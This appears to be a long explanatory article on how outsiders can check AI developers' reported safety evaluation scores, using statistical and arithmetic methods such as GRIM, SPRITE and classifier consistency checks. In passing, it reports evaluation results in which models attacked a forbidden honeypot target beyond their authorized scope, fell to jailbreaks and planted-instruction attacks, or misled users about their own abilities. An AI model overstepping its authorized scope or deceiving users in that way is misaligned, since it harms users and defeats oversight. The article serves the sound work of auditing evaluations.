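# Can outsiders detect errors or inflation in the safety evaluation numbers AI developers report?

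## What developers report and what can be wrong with it

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, or model card, that describes the model and reports how it did on the developer's tests. Many of those tests concern safety. They measure, for example, how often the model refuses to help with a crime, how often it misleads the user, and how much it could help somebody build a weapon. Each test, or evaluation, consists of a set of items for the model to answer and a rule for grading the answers. The reported score is usually a percentage. The developer chooses the items, runs the model, grades the answers and calculates the score, but seldom publishes the model's answers.

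People outside the company rely on the scores. Reporters repeat them, customers compare them, and governments increasingly want someone to check them. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have a stake in good results, and that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if its report is selective or unclear.

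### From a set of prompts to a sentence

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, give or take 0.73 percentage points. The evaluation uses harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model answers each request, a grader decides whether the answer helped with the harm, a script calculates the share of harmless answers, and someone puts the result in a table with a sentence interpreting it. Each step can go wrong, and most also involve a choice with no single right answer.

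A model's safety score depends largely on which prompts the developer chooses. OpenAI built some of the refusal tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing prompts this way makes the tests harder, but it also biases comparisons with older models. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusal training), OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and it notes that low scores for those models are therefore expected. A new model that was no safer overall would still tend to beat its predecessor on prompts chosen for the predecessor's failures. This may explain part of the gap in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it.

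Old test items carry a different risk, contamination, which occurs when the questions or their answers are in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. The new flaws may also be harder, so the gap alone doesn't measure contamination.

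Scores also depend on the test setup. Anthropic's 94.67% is for Fable 5.1 without added instructions, as programmers reach it through the company's interface (the API). On claude.ai, where Anthropic puts standing instructions before every conversation, the same model scores 99.53%. Its failure rate is 5.33% in the first setup and 0.47% in the second, a roughly elevenfold difference. Fable 5.1 ranks last of the five Claude models in the table on the first score but is only 0.01 percentage points behind the best on the second. Anthropic reports both scores, but a developer could report only one and the number would still be true. The setup can change scores on tests of ability even more. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra solved 99.9% of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a powerful harness (the software and tools around the model) and 63%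 with the standard one.

The score on a harmful-request test depends on how the grader defines harm. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and the grader flagged many answers that discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. A laxer rule would have given a higher score from the same transcripts. In another test in the same card, the model under test also judges whether an attack used the intended flaw. That is probably fine for a plain factual check, but an outsider would want to see a sample of the verdicts.

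Developers choose what to count as a success, and that choice changes the rate they report. Anthropic gave its models 250 tries at attacking an old version of the Firefox browser, with half marks for partial control and full marks for a working exploit. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in 52.4% of tries and at least half marks in 87.2%. Both figures are honest summaries of the same results. Developers also choose the denominator, the number of items or attempts behind the percentage. OpenAI reports an 8.5% success rate for attacks that plant hostile instructions in material Astra reads. This is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts gets through, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

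Most reporting mistakes are mundane. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later, it corrected figures that carried the wrong model's name and a sentence that gave the wrong effort level (the setting for how much the model reasons). OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test. The corrected card lists 64.7 for the professional version and the launch post lists 63.4, so if the launch figure came from the faulty run, the error made Astra look slightly worse. Charts can also misrepresent the numbers they plot. In the deception chart shown at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, the bars did not match their labels.

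Finally, announcements tend to leave out the conditions behind a result. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard hacking exercise and a chance to cheat by attacking a honeypot, a second target planted in the surrounding software. The launch post reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases. In the system card, OpenAI adds that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, and that a 0% result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

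### How far a score moves by luck

Even a flawless run has some luck in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool that the developer could have asked. Another draw would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference, measured from the score the model would get over the whole pool. For items that a model either passes or fails, it is

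√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. A model with 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, here from roughly 74% to 86%. Two models three points apart on such a test may not differ at all.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Anthropic's 250 Firefox tries were five tries at each of 50 kinds of crash. Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards around it) succeeded in 245 tries, or 98.0%. If all 250 tries were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. If the five tries at each crash always had the same result, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be 2.0 points. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing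 for such grouping tripled the standard error.

An outsider can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the number of answers from the margin of error. The table with Fable 5.1's 94.67% does not give the number of prompts or define the margins. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the 0.73-point margin on that score implies about 3,600 independent answers, while the 0.08-point margin on the claude.ai score implies about 28,000. This difference need not be an error. Anthropic may have run the two versions different numbers of times, or widened the first margin because the failures cluster (it reports that illegal substances account for most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5). One more column in the table would have let readers tell which explanation is correct.

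Choosing the best of several runs also biases the score upward. OpenAI states in the launch post that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. Suppose a model had a true score of 80% at each of five effort levels, and its measured scores varied independently with a standard error of 2.8 points. The highest of the five would average about 83%. In practice the bias is smaller, because the runs share the same questions and their scores rise and fall together to some extent.

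A reported failure rate of 0% needs separate treatment because the formula gives it a standard error of zero, however few attempts were made. Zero failures in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and zero in 300 with about 1%, so readers need the number of attempts to interpret the result.

### Error, inflation, inconsistency, improbability

A reported number can be suspect in four ways. An *error* is a figure that is not what the described test produced, like the HealthBench scores from the misconfigured run. *Inflation* is a figure that makes the model look better or safer than a fair run of the described test would. An *inconsistency* is a conflict between two reported figures, or between a figure and the description of the test. An *improbable* figure is one that the test could have produced but hardly ever would. For example, if a developer tested a model whose true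 score was 80% on ten fresh sets of 198 questions, the chance of all ten scores falling within half a point of 80% would be much less than one in a million.

Inconsistencies are the easiest of these problems for outsiders to find, but they prove the least. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 gives Fable 5 a score of 96% for long conversations about self-harm on claude.ai, while the later card for Fable 5.1 gives Fable 5 100%. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine evaluation updates, and the earlier figure's six-point margin covers the difference. The gap is bigger on the honeypot test, where GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time according to the system card and 48.2% according to the launch post. The card's figure is for maximum effort, while the post uses the best result at any effort level. For a test of misconduct, the best result might be Sol's lowest rate,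 which would explain the gap. The lower figure is also against OpenAI's interest, because it makes Astra's improvement look smaller.

A result can be inflated even when every reported figure is accurate. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI advertised as scoring 88.7% on a general knowledge test. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but the models it was compared with had not. When tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption, but readers had to work out that the other models had been tested differently.

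None of this establishes intent, because the same wrong number can come from a typo, a bug in the grader, an optimistic choice among defensible setups, or a lie. Chan, a critic of the companies, accepts that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because measuring models is difficult. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that Astra's rate on the company's internal hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The benchmark seems to measure how often a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card does not even include the number of test items. With that number, outsiders could at least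 test whether chance could explain the halving of Astra's rate. To learn why someone changed the figure, they would need the drafts and messages, or an account from a person who was there.

### Which way a score flatters

To judge whether a number is inflated, a reader has to know which direction favors the developer. Higher rates look better for refusals of harmful requests, while lower rates look better for deception or hallucination. But a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so Anthropic also reports how often the model refuses harmless ones. A developer also benefits when the older or rival models it uses for comparison score badly, so their scores deserve as much suspicion as those of its own model.

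Tests of dangerous capability are harder to interpret because a developer can benefit from either a high or a low score. OpenAI presents Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench as a selling point in the first paragraph of its launch post. The same ability brings the model to the Critical level under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that level requires safeguards even for use inside the company. A weaker result would have been less useful for marketing but would have made the model easier to release.

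Developers have little reason to advertise a model's skill with biological weapons, so a low score suits them better. Chan describes an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan such a weapon. It split the work into five stages, and experts with the model did better at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, applied a correction that made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that their sum did show a significant effect. Such corrections are standard practice for preventing false alarms, but this one made the result more reassuring about safety. An auditor who checks only for scores that are too high will therefore miss results that understate a dangerous capability.

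### Who gets to see what

How much of this an outsider can catch depends on their access, which comes in roughly four levels. Published summaries are system cards, launch posts and archived versions of both. Item-level results record each question, answer and grade. Access to the model itself lets an outsider rerun a test. Internal records include discarded runs, training logs, drafts and staff messages.

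| Level of access | Journalist | Hired auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Item-level results | Rarely | Sometimes, for agreed tests | By agreement or legal order |
| The model | Released version | Often also versions with fewer safeguards | Released version; others by agreement or legal order |
| Internal records | Leaks and sources | Selected records, under conditions | By agreement or legal order |

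The column for hired auditors varies most. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards for about 74 hours, and the testers reported 11 candidate breaks. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that one was work its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that were each permissible. Anthropic may well be right, but only someone with the transcripts can check its conclusion.

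Access to internal records is newer and more limited. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become embedded assessors, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors get access to some internal models, training processes and employees, and they may publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom describe what access the evaluators had, so readers often cannot judge such limits.

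Most people, then, have only the published summaries and perhaps the released model. Scientists have long been in the same position with one another's papers, and some have learned to test the published statistics without the data. In a famous early case, in 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Gregor Mendel's published counts of pea plants were closer to the predicted ratios than chance should allow. The practice became much more systematic in psychology and medicine in the 2010s, as failed replications and several fraud cases made researchers less trusting. Its tools work because numbers from a real study constrain one another. For example, a percentage has to be possible given its denominator, and repeated measurements have to vary. AI evaluations are experiments too, though Miller complains that the people who run them have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing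 experiments. The simplest of these tools is the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of answers behind it.

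## Arithmetic checks for impossible numbers

Psychologists often ask people to rate something in whole numbers and then publish the average. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) points out that such an average can take only certain values, so a reader can sometimes spot an impossible one without seeing any of the answers. In the paper's invented example, 28 people each give a rating from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers could have averaged 5.19.

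GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Granularity is the gap between neighbouring possible values, which for n whole-number answers is 1/n. The test carries over to AI evaluations because a pass rate is also an average, in which every pass counts as 1 and every failure as 0. To check one:

1. Write the reported percentage as a fraction and multiply it by the denominator, n.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number, which is the likeliest number of passes.
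3. Divide that number by n and round to as many decimal places as the developer used.
4. Compare the answer with the reported score. If they differ, no whole number of passes gives that score.

Anthropic published scores of 52.4%, 87.2% and 98.0% on the Firefox browser, each out of 250 attempts. With 250 attempts, every possible score is a multiple of 0.4%, so three in four one-decimal percentages can't occur. All three published figures pass this check, as they correspond to exactly 131, 218 and 245 attempts. Three arbitrary one-decimal percentages would all pass only about one time in 64.

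### GPT-5 and the 477 tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a problem and has to write a fix, which automatic tests grade. Developers mostly use the score to advertise coding ability, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also lists the benchmark among its tests for AI self-improvement, one of the dangers the company tracks.

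OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025) reported a score of 74.9% for the new model and specified that all runs used a fixed subset of 477 tasks. A score of exactly 74.9% would mean solving 357.27 tasks. Solving 357 gives 74.84%, which rounds to 74.8%, and solving 358 gives 75.05%, which rounds to 75.1%, so a single pass over 477 tasks cannot produce the reported score.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) also has a table of SWE-bench scores for seven models, and five of the scores (74.9, 71.0, 69.1, 54.6 and 23.6) are impossible for a single pass. The other two (68.1 and 54.7) are possible. Unusual rounding doesn't explain this. If OpenAI always rounded up, 357 solved tasks would give 74.9%, but no number of solved tasks would give 71.0%. Always rounding down would allow 71.0% (339 tasks) but not 74.9%.

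Averaging explains it. If OpenAI ran GPT-5 on the tasks twice and averaged the two scores, there would be 954 attempts, and 715 successes would give 74.948%, which rounds to 74.9%. All seven scores in the table are possible with two runs.

Neither GPT-5 post mentions averaging SWE-bench runs, but OpenAI disclosed the practice that same month in the gpt-oss model card. The card's scores for two older models, o3 and o4-mini, are averages over four tries at each of the same 477 tasks. With 1,908 attempts, any one-decimal score is possible. OpenAI probably did something similar with GPT-5. If so, the number is fine and the launch posts left out a detail of the test setup.

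Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 posts, reports 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and specifies that the score covers all 500 problems. A single pass can't produce that score, because solving 372 problems gives 74.4% and solving 373 gives 74.6%. Anthropic's methodology note describes the tools it gave the model but doesn't mention averaging either. Averaging two passes could again produce the reported score, with 745 successes in 1,000 attempts.

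Averaging is good practice because it makes a score depend less on luck, and a developer can disclose it in one clause. For instance, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) defines its main pass rates as the mean of five runs, with a 95% confidence interval. The failures above therefore mean that a figure doesn't match an incomplete description of the test, and they are weak evidence of anything worse.

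An outsider can also use GRIM to learn about runs that a developer didn't describe. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 mathematics problems. One pass can give 93.3% or 96.7% but nothing in between, and two to seven passes can't give 94.6% either. Eight can, with 227 correct answers out of 240. So if every problem counted equally and OpenAI ran each one the same number of times, it ran the competition at least eight times.

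### Where the check loses its grip

GRIM works only while the gaps between possible scores are wider than the rounding. A percentage with one decimal place is really a fraction with three, so there are 1,000 values it could take, from 0.0% to 99.9%. A test with n items can produce only about n of them. The share of values that are impossible is therefore

P = max(0, (10^D − n) / 10^D)

where D is the number of decimal places in the fraction, here 3. This is the formula in scrutiny's *GRIM*, a guide to a free software package for such checks, simplified to the case of one answer per item. For averages over several passes, n is the total number of attempts. The table applies the formula to the 477 tasks.

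| Passes averaged | Attempts | Impossible values, one decimal | Impossible values, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 | 52.3% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 954 | 4.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 1,431 | None | 85.7% |
| 4 | 1,908 | None | 80.9% |

A wrong figure thus has roughly an even chance of failing GRIM if it comes from one pass through the test, and no chance if it is an average of three. Several wrong figures are easier to catch. If a table contained 20 arbitrary one-decimal scores, each reported as an average of two passes, the chance that at least one was impossible would be about 61%. An extra decimal place makes the check stronger still. If OpenAI had reported GPT-5's score to two decimal places, an arbitrary figure would fail four times in five even with four passes. Rounding to whole percentages makes the check useless for any test with 100 items or more, and many safety tests are bigger than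 that. The gpt-oss card includes one with 350 virology questions and another with 108 questions on laboratory protocols.

Partial credit can make a correct average look impossible. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 got full marks in 131 of 250 attempts and half marks in another 87, so its average mark would be (131 + 43.5) / 250, or 69.8%. An auditor who assumed that every attempt scored 0 or 1 would wrongly declare 69.8% impossible, because 174 successes give 69.6% and 175 give 70.0%. Because marks come in halves, the right denominator is 500.

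Some safety scores contain less obvious partial credit. OpenAI tested whether a model can break into computer systems by running it 16 times on each hacking exercise and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The usual estimate is the fraction of possible sets of 12 attempts, drawn from the 16, that include a success. One success in 16 then gives the model a score of 0.75 for that exercise, two give 0.95, and three give about 0.993. An average of such scores can take almost any value. Weighted scores have the same problem. If a developer averages its results over policy areas with different numbers of prompts, the total number of prompts is no longer the right denominator, although someone who knew the size of each area could still work out which averages are possible.

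*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a similar dispute in psychology. A critic applied GRIM to experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal in women, and flagged several averages as impossible. The experimenters replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, so the denominator was two or three times the number of people. Some of the flagged averages were possible with the larger denominator.

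An outside checker can just as easily pick the wrong denominator in a system card. On one biology test, OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile score among 12 human experts, which is 36.4%. No whole number of correct answers out of the test's 156 questions gives 36.4%, but this is weak evidence of an error, because OpenAI doesn't report how many questions each expert answered, and a percentile may fall between two experts' scores. Denominators also vary between developers who use the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, uses 484. GPT-5's score of 74.9% is impossible for a single pass over 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks, so confusing these denominators can't explain it. Developers may also shrink a denominator without announcing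 it, for example by dropping answers that their software could not read.

Passing GRIM is weak evidence that a score is right. Someone inventing a result could choose a whole number of successes, divide by n and pass every time. A grader that marks good answers wrong also produces percentages that pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved. The company did the audit because problems remained in the benchmark's grading, and arithmetic on the published scores could not have found them.

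### How much the missing tasks could matter

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run reliably on its systems. Outsiders can't tell how GPT-5 would have done on them, but they can calculate the best and worst cases. The model solved an average of about 357.3 of the other 477 tasks. If it had failed all 23, its score on the full set would have been 357.3 / 500, or about 71.5%. If it had solved all 23, the score would have been 380.3 / 500, or about 76.1%. The gap between the two is 23/500, or 4.6 points, whatever the model scored on the 477.

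OpenAI had published the lower bound for an earlier model. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, reports 54.6% on the 477 tasks and adds that the score becomes 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. The GPT-5 posts don't give a lower bound. Readers can still check whether OpenAI picked the omissions to suit its new model, because the developer post names all 23 tasks. They are the same 23 that OpenAI named in April, so it had settled on the list months before it launched GPT-5.

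The bounds matter because the two scores were so close. OpenAI called GPT-5 the state of the art with 74.9%, against 74.5% for Opus 4.1. To match Opus on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have had to solve about 15 of the missing 23, or two thirds. If those tasks were about as hard as the others, it would have solved about 17 and kept a tiny lead. But tasks that cause trouble for the testing software may not be typical. Anthropic pointed out in its own post that OpenAI's scores came from the smaller set.

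By September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the company had fixed the problem and was reporting on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, which is inside the range of 71.5% to 76.1% and below Opus 4.1's score. We can't reliably infer from this how many of the 23 restored tasks GPT-5 solved. Subtracting the earlier total of 357.3 from the new total of 364 gives 6.7, or about seven, but only if GPT-5 did equally well on the other 477 tasks both times. Chance or a change in the test setup could have moved that score by a point or two. The bounds are safer because they don't depend on such an assumption.

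### Standard deviations and the data behind them

In some safety evaluations, a grader rates each answer on a scale instead of marking it pass or fail. The developer may then report the average rating and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the average. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended GRIM to standard deviations.

The reason it works is easiest to see from the sum of the squared ratings. Suppose a grader rates ten answers from 1 (useless to an attacker) to 5 (very useful), and the average is 3.4. The ratings then add up to 34. Their squares must also add up to a whole number, Q, and the standard deviation is

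√( Q/10 − 3.4² )

Q has to be even here, because the square of an odd number is odd and the square of an even number is even, so the squares and the ratings have totals of the same kind. If Q is 124, the standard deviation is 0.92. The next possible value of Q is 126, which gives 1.02. A report of ten whole-number ratings with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.00 is therefore impossible, even though both numbers look ordinary and the average passes GRIM. (Many researchers divide by 9 instead of 10 when they calculate the standard deviation. The possible values are then 0.97 and 1.07, and 1.00 is still impossible.)

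Anaya found the test by having a computer list the variances (squared standard deviations) of small sets of whole numbers and noticing that the digits after the decimal point repeat in a regular pattern. His program first applies GRIM to the average, then checks whether the variance fits the pattern, and finally whether it can occur with that average. The test is strongest for small samples, small standard deviations and figures with many decimals. For pass-or-fail items it becomes trivial, because the average fixes the standard deviation. A pass rate of 80% always comes with a standard deviation of 0.40 (very slightly more with the formula that divides by n − 1), and any other figure is wrong.

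When the average and standard deviation are possible, an outsider can use SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) to find ratings that could have produced them. The program starts with any set of ratings that has the right average. It then repeatedly moves one rating up a point and another down a point, which leaves the average unchanged, until the standard deviation matches the reported one. Repeating this from many random starting points produces a collection of possible datasets.

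If ten ratings have an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.02 (dividing by 10), only four datasets fit, ignoring the order of the answers, so all of them can be listed.

| Answers rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

From two summary numbers, the outsider can work out that at least four of the ten answers got a 4 or a 5, and that no more than two got a 5. If the developer counted a 4 as useful to an attacker but wrote that only two answers were at all useful, that claim would contradict the table of results. With hundreds of ratings, there are too many possible datasets to list, so SPRITE finds only a sample. The sample can still be informative, for example if every dataset in it includes extreme ratings that the developer never mentioned.

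### Redoing the developer's sums

Other checks recompute one published number from others. The best known in psychology is statcheck, a program that searches articles for statistical results in a standard format, such as "t(53) = 3.56, p < .001". The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. The t value measures a difference between groups relative to its standard error, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate the p-value. Here it would get about 0.0008, which agrees with the report. The program singles out mismatches in which a nonsignificant result was reported as significant.

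That example comes from the study of flying pigs, which shows that a result can pass statcheck even when the averages behind it are impossible. The t value follows exactly from the reported averages and standard deviations, which Brown and Heathers regard as suspicious. A researcher with real data would normally compute t before rounding, so recomputing it from the rounded figures often gives a slightly different answer. An exact match with impossible averages could mean that somebody made up the averages and calculated t from them.

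System cards rarely report t values, so statcheck can check little in them. But they contain many differences and ratios that a reader can recompute by hand. For example, a human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. Suppose the groups scored 50% and 20%, both rounded to whole numbers. The true ratio could be as low as 49.5 / 20.5, or 2.41, and as high as 50.5 / 19.5, or 2.59. A reported uplift of 3 would be inconsistent with these scores, but 2.55 could be correct, even though 50 / 20 is 2.5.

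OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's factual accuracy are mostly consistent with its published figures. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had about six times fewer hallucinations than o3 across three sets of questions. The developer post gives the rates as 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.2% for o3 on one set, 1.2% and 6.8% on another, and 2.8% and 23.5% on the third. The o3 rates are about 5.2, 5.7 and 8.4 times the GPT-5 rates, so "about six" is a fair summary, although the lowest ratio is closer to five.

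The April post about GPT-4.1 is less consistent. OpenAI wrote near the top that the model improved on GPT-4.5 by 26.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but the table at the end lists 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 38.0% for GPT-4.5, a difference of 16.6 points. A gain of 26.6 points would mean that GPT-4.5 scored 28.0%, worse than the 33.2% listed for the older GPT-4o. Four other gains that the post states in percentage points, on this benchmark and three others, match the tables. The most likely explanation is a one-digit typo, but the error overstates GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5 by ten points.

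Mistakes of this kind can also understate a model's improvement. OpenAI described GPT-5's 88% on a code-editing test as a one-third reduction in the error rate compared with o3. Its table lists o3 at 79.6%. If that figure is right, the error rate fell from 20.4% to 12.0%, a reduction of 41%. OpenAI may have used another o3 result for the comparison.

### Counting backwards from a classifier's scores

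Many AI safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless. A classifier can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one, and developers can choose from many scores to describe how often it makes these errors. All these scores are calculated from the same few counts, so each one limits what the others can be, and these limits are much tighter than those on a single percentage reported alone.

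*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns this into a general test. True positives (TP) are the number of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and true negatives (TN) are the number of harmless requests that it lets through. An outsider who knows how many requests of each kind were in the test can calculate the scores from TP and TN. The paper's algorithm tries every possible pair of whole numbers for TP and TN, calculates the scores that each pair would give, and keeps the pairs that match all the reported scores within rounding. If no pair matches, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

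In their example, a test set has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, and there are three reported scores:

- accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right: (TP + TN) / 7,000
- negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the items it lets through that really are negative: TN / (TN + 1,000 − TP)
- F1, which combines the share of positives that it flags with the share of its flags that are correct: 2TP / (TP + 7,000 − TN)

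The NPV is 0.9401 and the F1 score is 0.4004. Fazekas and Kovács allow each score to be off by 0.0001, in case someone rounded it up or down instead of to the nearest value, and they find two solutions. TP is 743 in both, and TN is either 4,031 or 4,032. At least one text version of the paper gives the accuracy as 0.6801, but this must be an error, since 743 + 4,031 correct answers out of 7,000 is 0.6820. A search with 0.6801 finds no solution, while a search with 0.6821 finds exactly the two pairs in the paper. If the scores were rounded to the nearest value, only 743 and 4,032 fit.

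An outsider can now work out the whole result from three scores. If the positives were harmful requests, the outsider would know that the classifier missed 257 of 1,000 and wrongly flagged 1,968 of 6,000 harmless ones. Only 27% of its flags were correct. A developer who reported only the NPV of 94% would have made the classifier look much better.

A computer can try all of the roughly six million pairs in moments. For larger tests, the program can use a shortcut. For each value of TP, it solves each score's formula for the range of TN that would fit, then checks whether the ranges share a whole number. This takes only 1,001 steps in the example. Fazekas and Kovács have released their tests as a free Python package, mlscorecheck, which covers 20 common scores.

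One version of the check needs no computer and no denominators. The share of harmful requests that a classifier flags is its sensitivity, and the share of harmless requests that it lets through is its specificity. With p harmful and n harmless requests,

accuracy = (p × sensitivity + n × specificity) / (p + n)

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it always lies between them. If a system card reported that a filter catches 91.5% of harmful requests, lets through 93.5% of harmless ones and has an accuracy of 94.1%, at least one of the numbers would be wrong, or they would come from different tests.

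Knowing the denominators makes the check stricter. If the test used 200 harmful and 800 harmless requests, the filter flagged 183 of the harmful ones (91.5%) and let through 748 of the harmless ones (93.5%), so its accuracy must be 931 / 1,000, or 93.1%. A reported accuracy of 92.1% would be impossible, even though it lies between the other two scores.

An outsider who doesn't have the denominators can still use the formula to estimate what share of the requests was harmful. The share is (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity), which for the consistent figures is (93.1 − 93.5) / (91.5 − 93.5), or 20%. Rounding makes this estimate unreliable when sensitivity and specificity are close, as they are here. The share matters because a poor filter can have high accuracy when most requests are harmless. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests, a filter that never flagged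 anything would be 86% accurate.

The classifier check also works on averaged scores. Researchers often split their data into several parts, calculate the scores for each part and report the averages. For these, Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, a technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy many conditions at once. In one example with five parts of about 300 items each, the average accuracy is 0.8290, the sensitivity 0.7391 and the specificity 0.8741. The program finds counts that fit these scores, but when they change the accuracy to 0.8280, it proves that no counts fit. For averaged scores, the check covers only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, and it requires the number of positive and negative items in every part. For a harmful-request filter tested in seven languages, a developer would have to publish 14 counts, two for each language.

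## Statistical checks for improbable numbers

Many wrong figures are arithmetically possible. A test can give the same score in all ten runs, and a model can withstand every attack, but a reader may reasonably doubt such results. A statistical check assumes that the developer ran the test in a certain way, for instance with independent attempts, and calculates the probability of a result at least as odd as the reported one. If that probability is one in a million, the assumption is almost certainly false. However, it may be false for harmless reasons, and AI tests often break the usual assumptions.

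### Zero failures

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt. The chance that it gets through 300 independent attempts without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To find the highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures in n attempts, solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit of 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. The rule requires only the number of attempts, so it works for any system card that reports that number.

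The limit is often too low. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, a reported failure rate of 0% in 300 attempts could include one failure, and the limit for one failure is about 1.6%. If the 300 attempts were 60 attacks tried five times each, the limit could be as high as 5%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

A reported zero can also be suspicious because graders make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would flag about six in 300, with only about a 0.2% chance of flagging none. The innocent explanation is that staff reviewed the flagged answers and cleared them, and a developer can easily say so.

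The rule treats the attempts as random draws from the attacks the model will face after release. Real attackers look for whatever works, so a limit of 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new kind of attack might succeed every time. Thousands more runs of OpenAI's honeypot test would lower the limit for its two planted services but provide little evidence about any other service.

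Zero recorded failures is also weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Suppose an older model failed three times in 300 trials and a new one never failed in the same number. If both had the same failure rate, all three failures would fall on the older model about one time in eight.

### Scores that vary too little

In the early 2010s, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn noticed published experiments in which the standard deviations of different groups were almost identical. Even if the groups really had the same spread, small samples should have produced noticeably different standard deviations. He simulated many honest experiments and counted how often the standard deviations were that similar.

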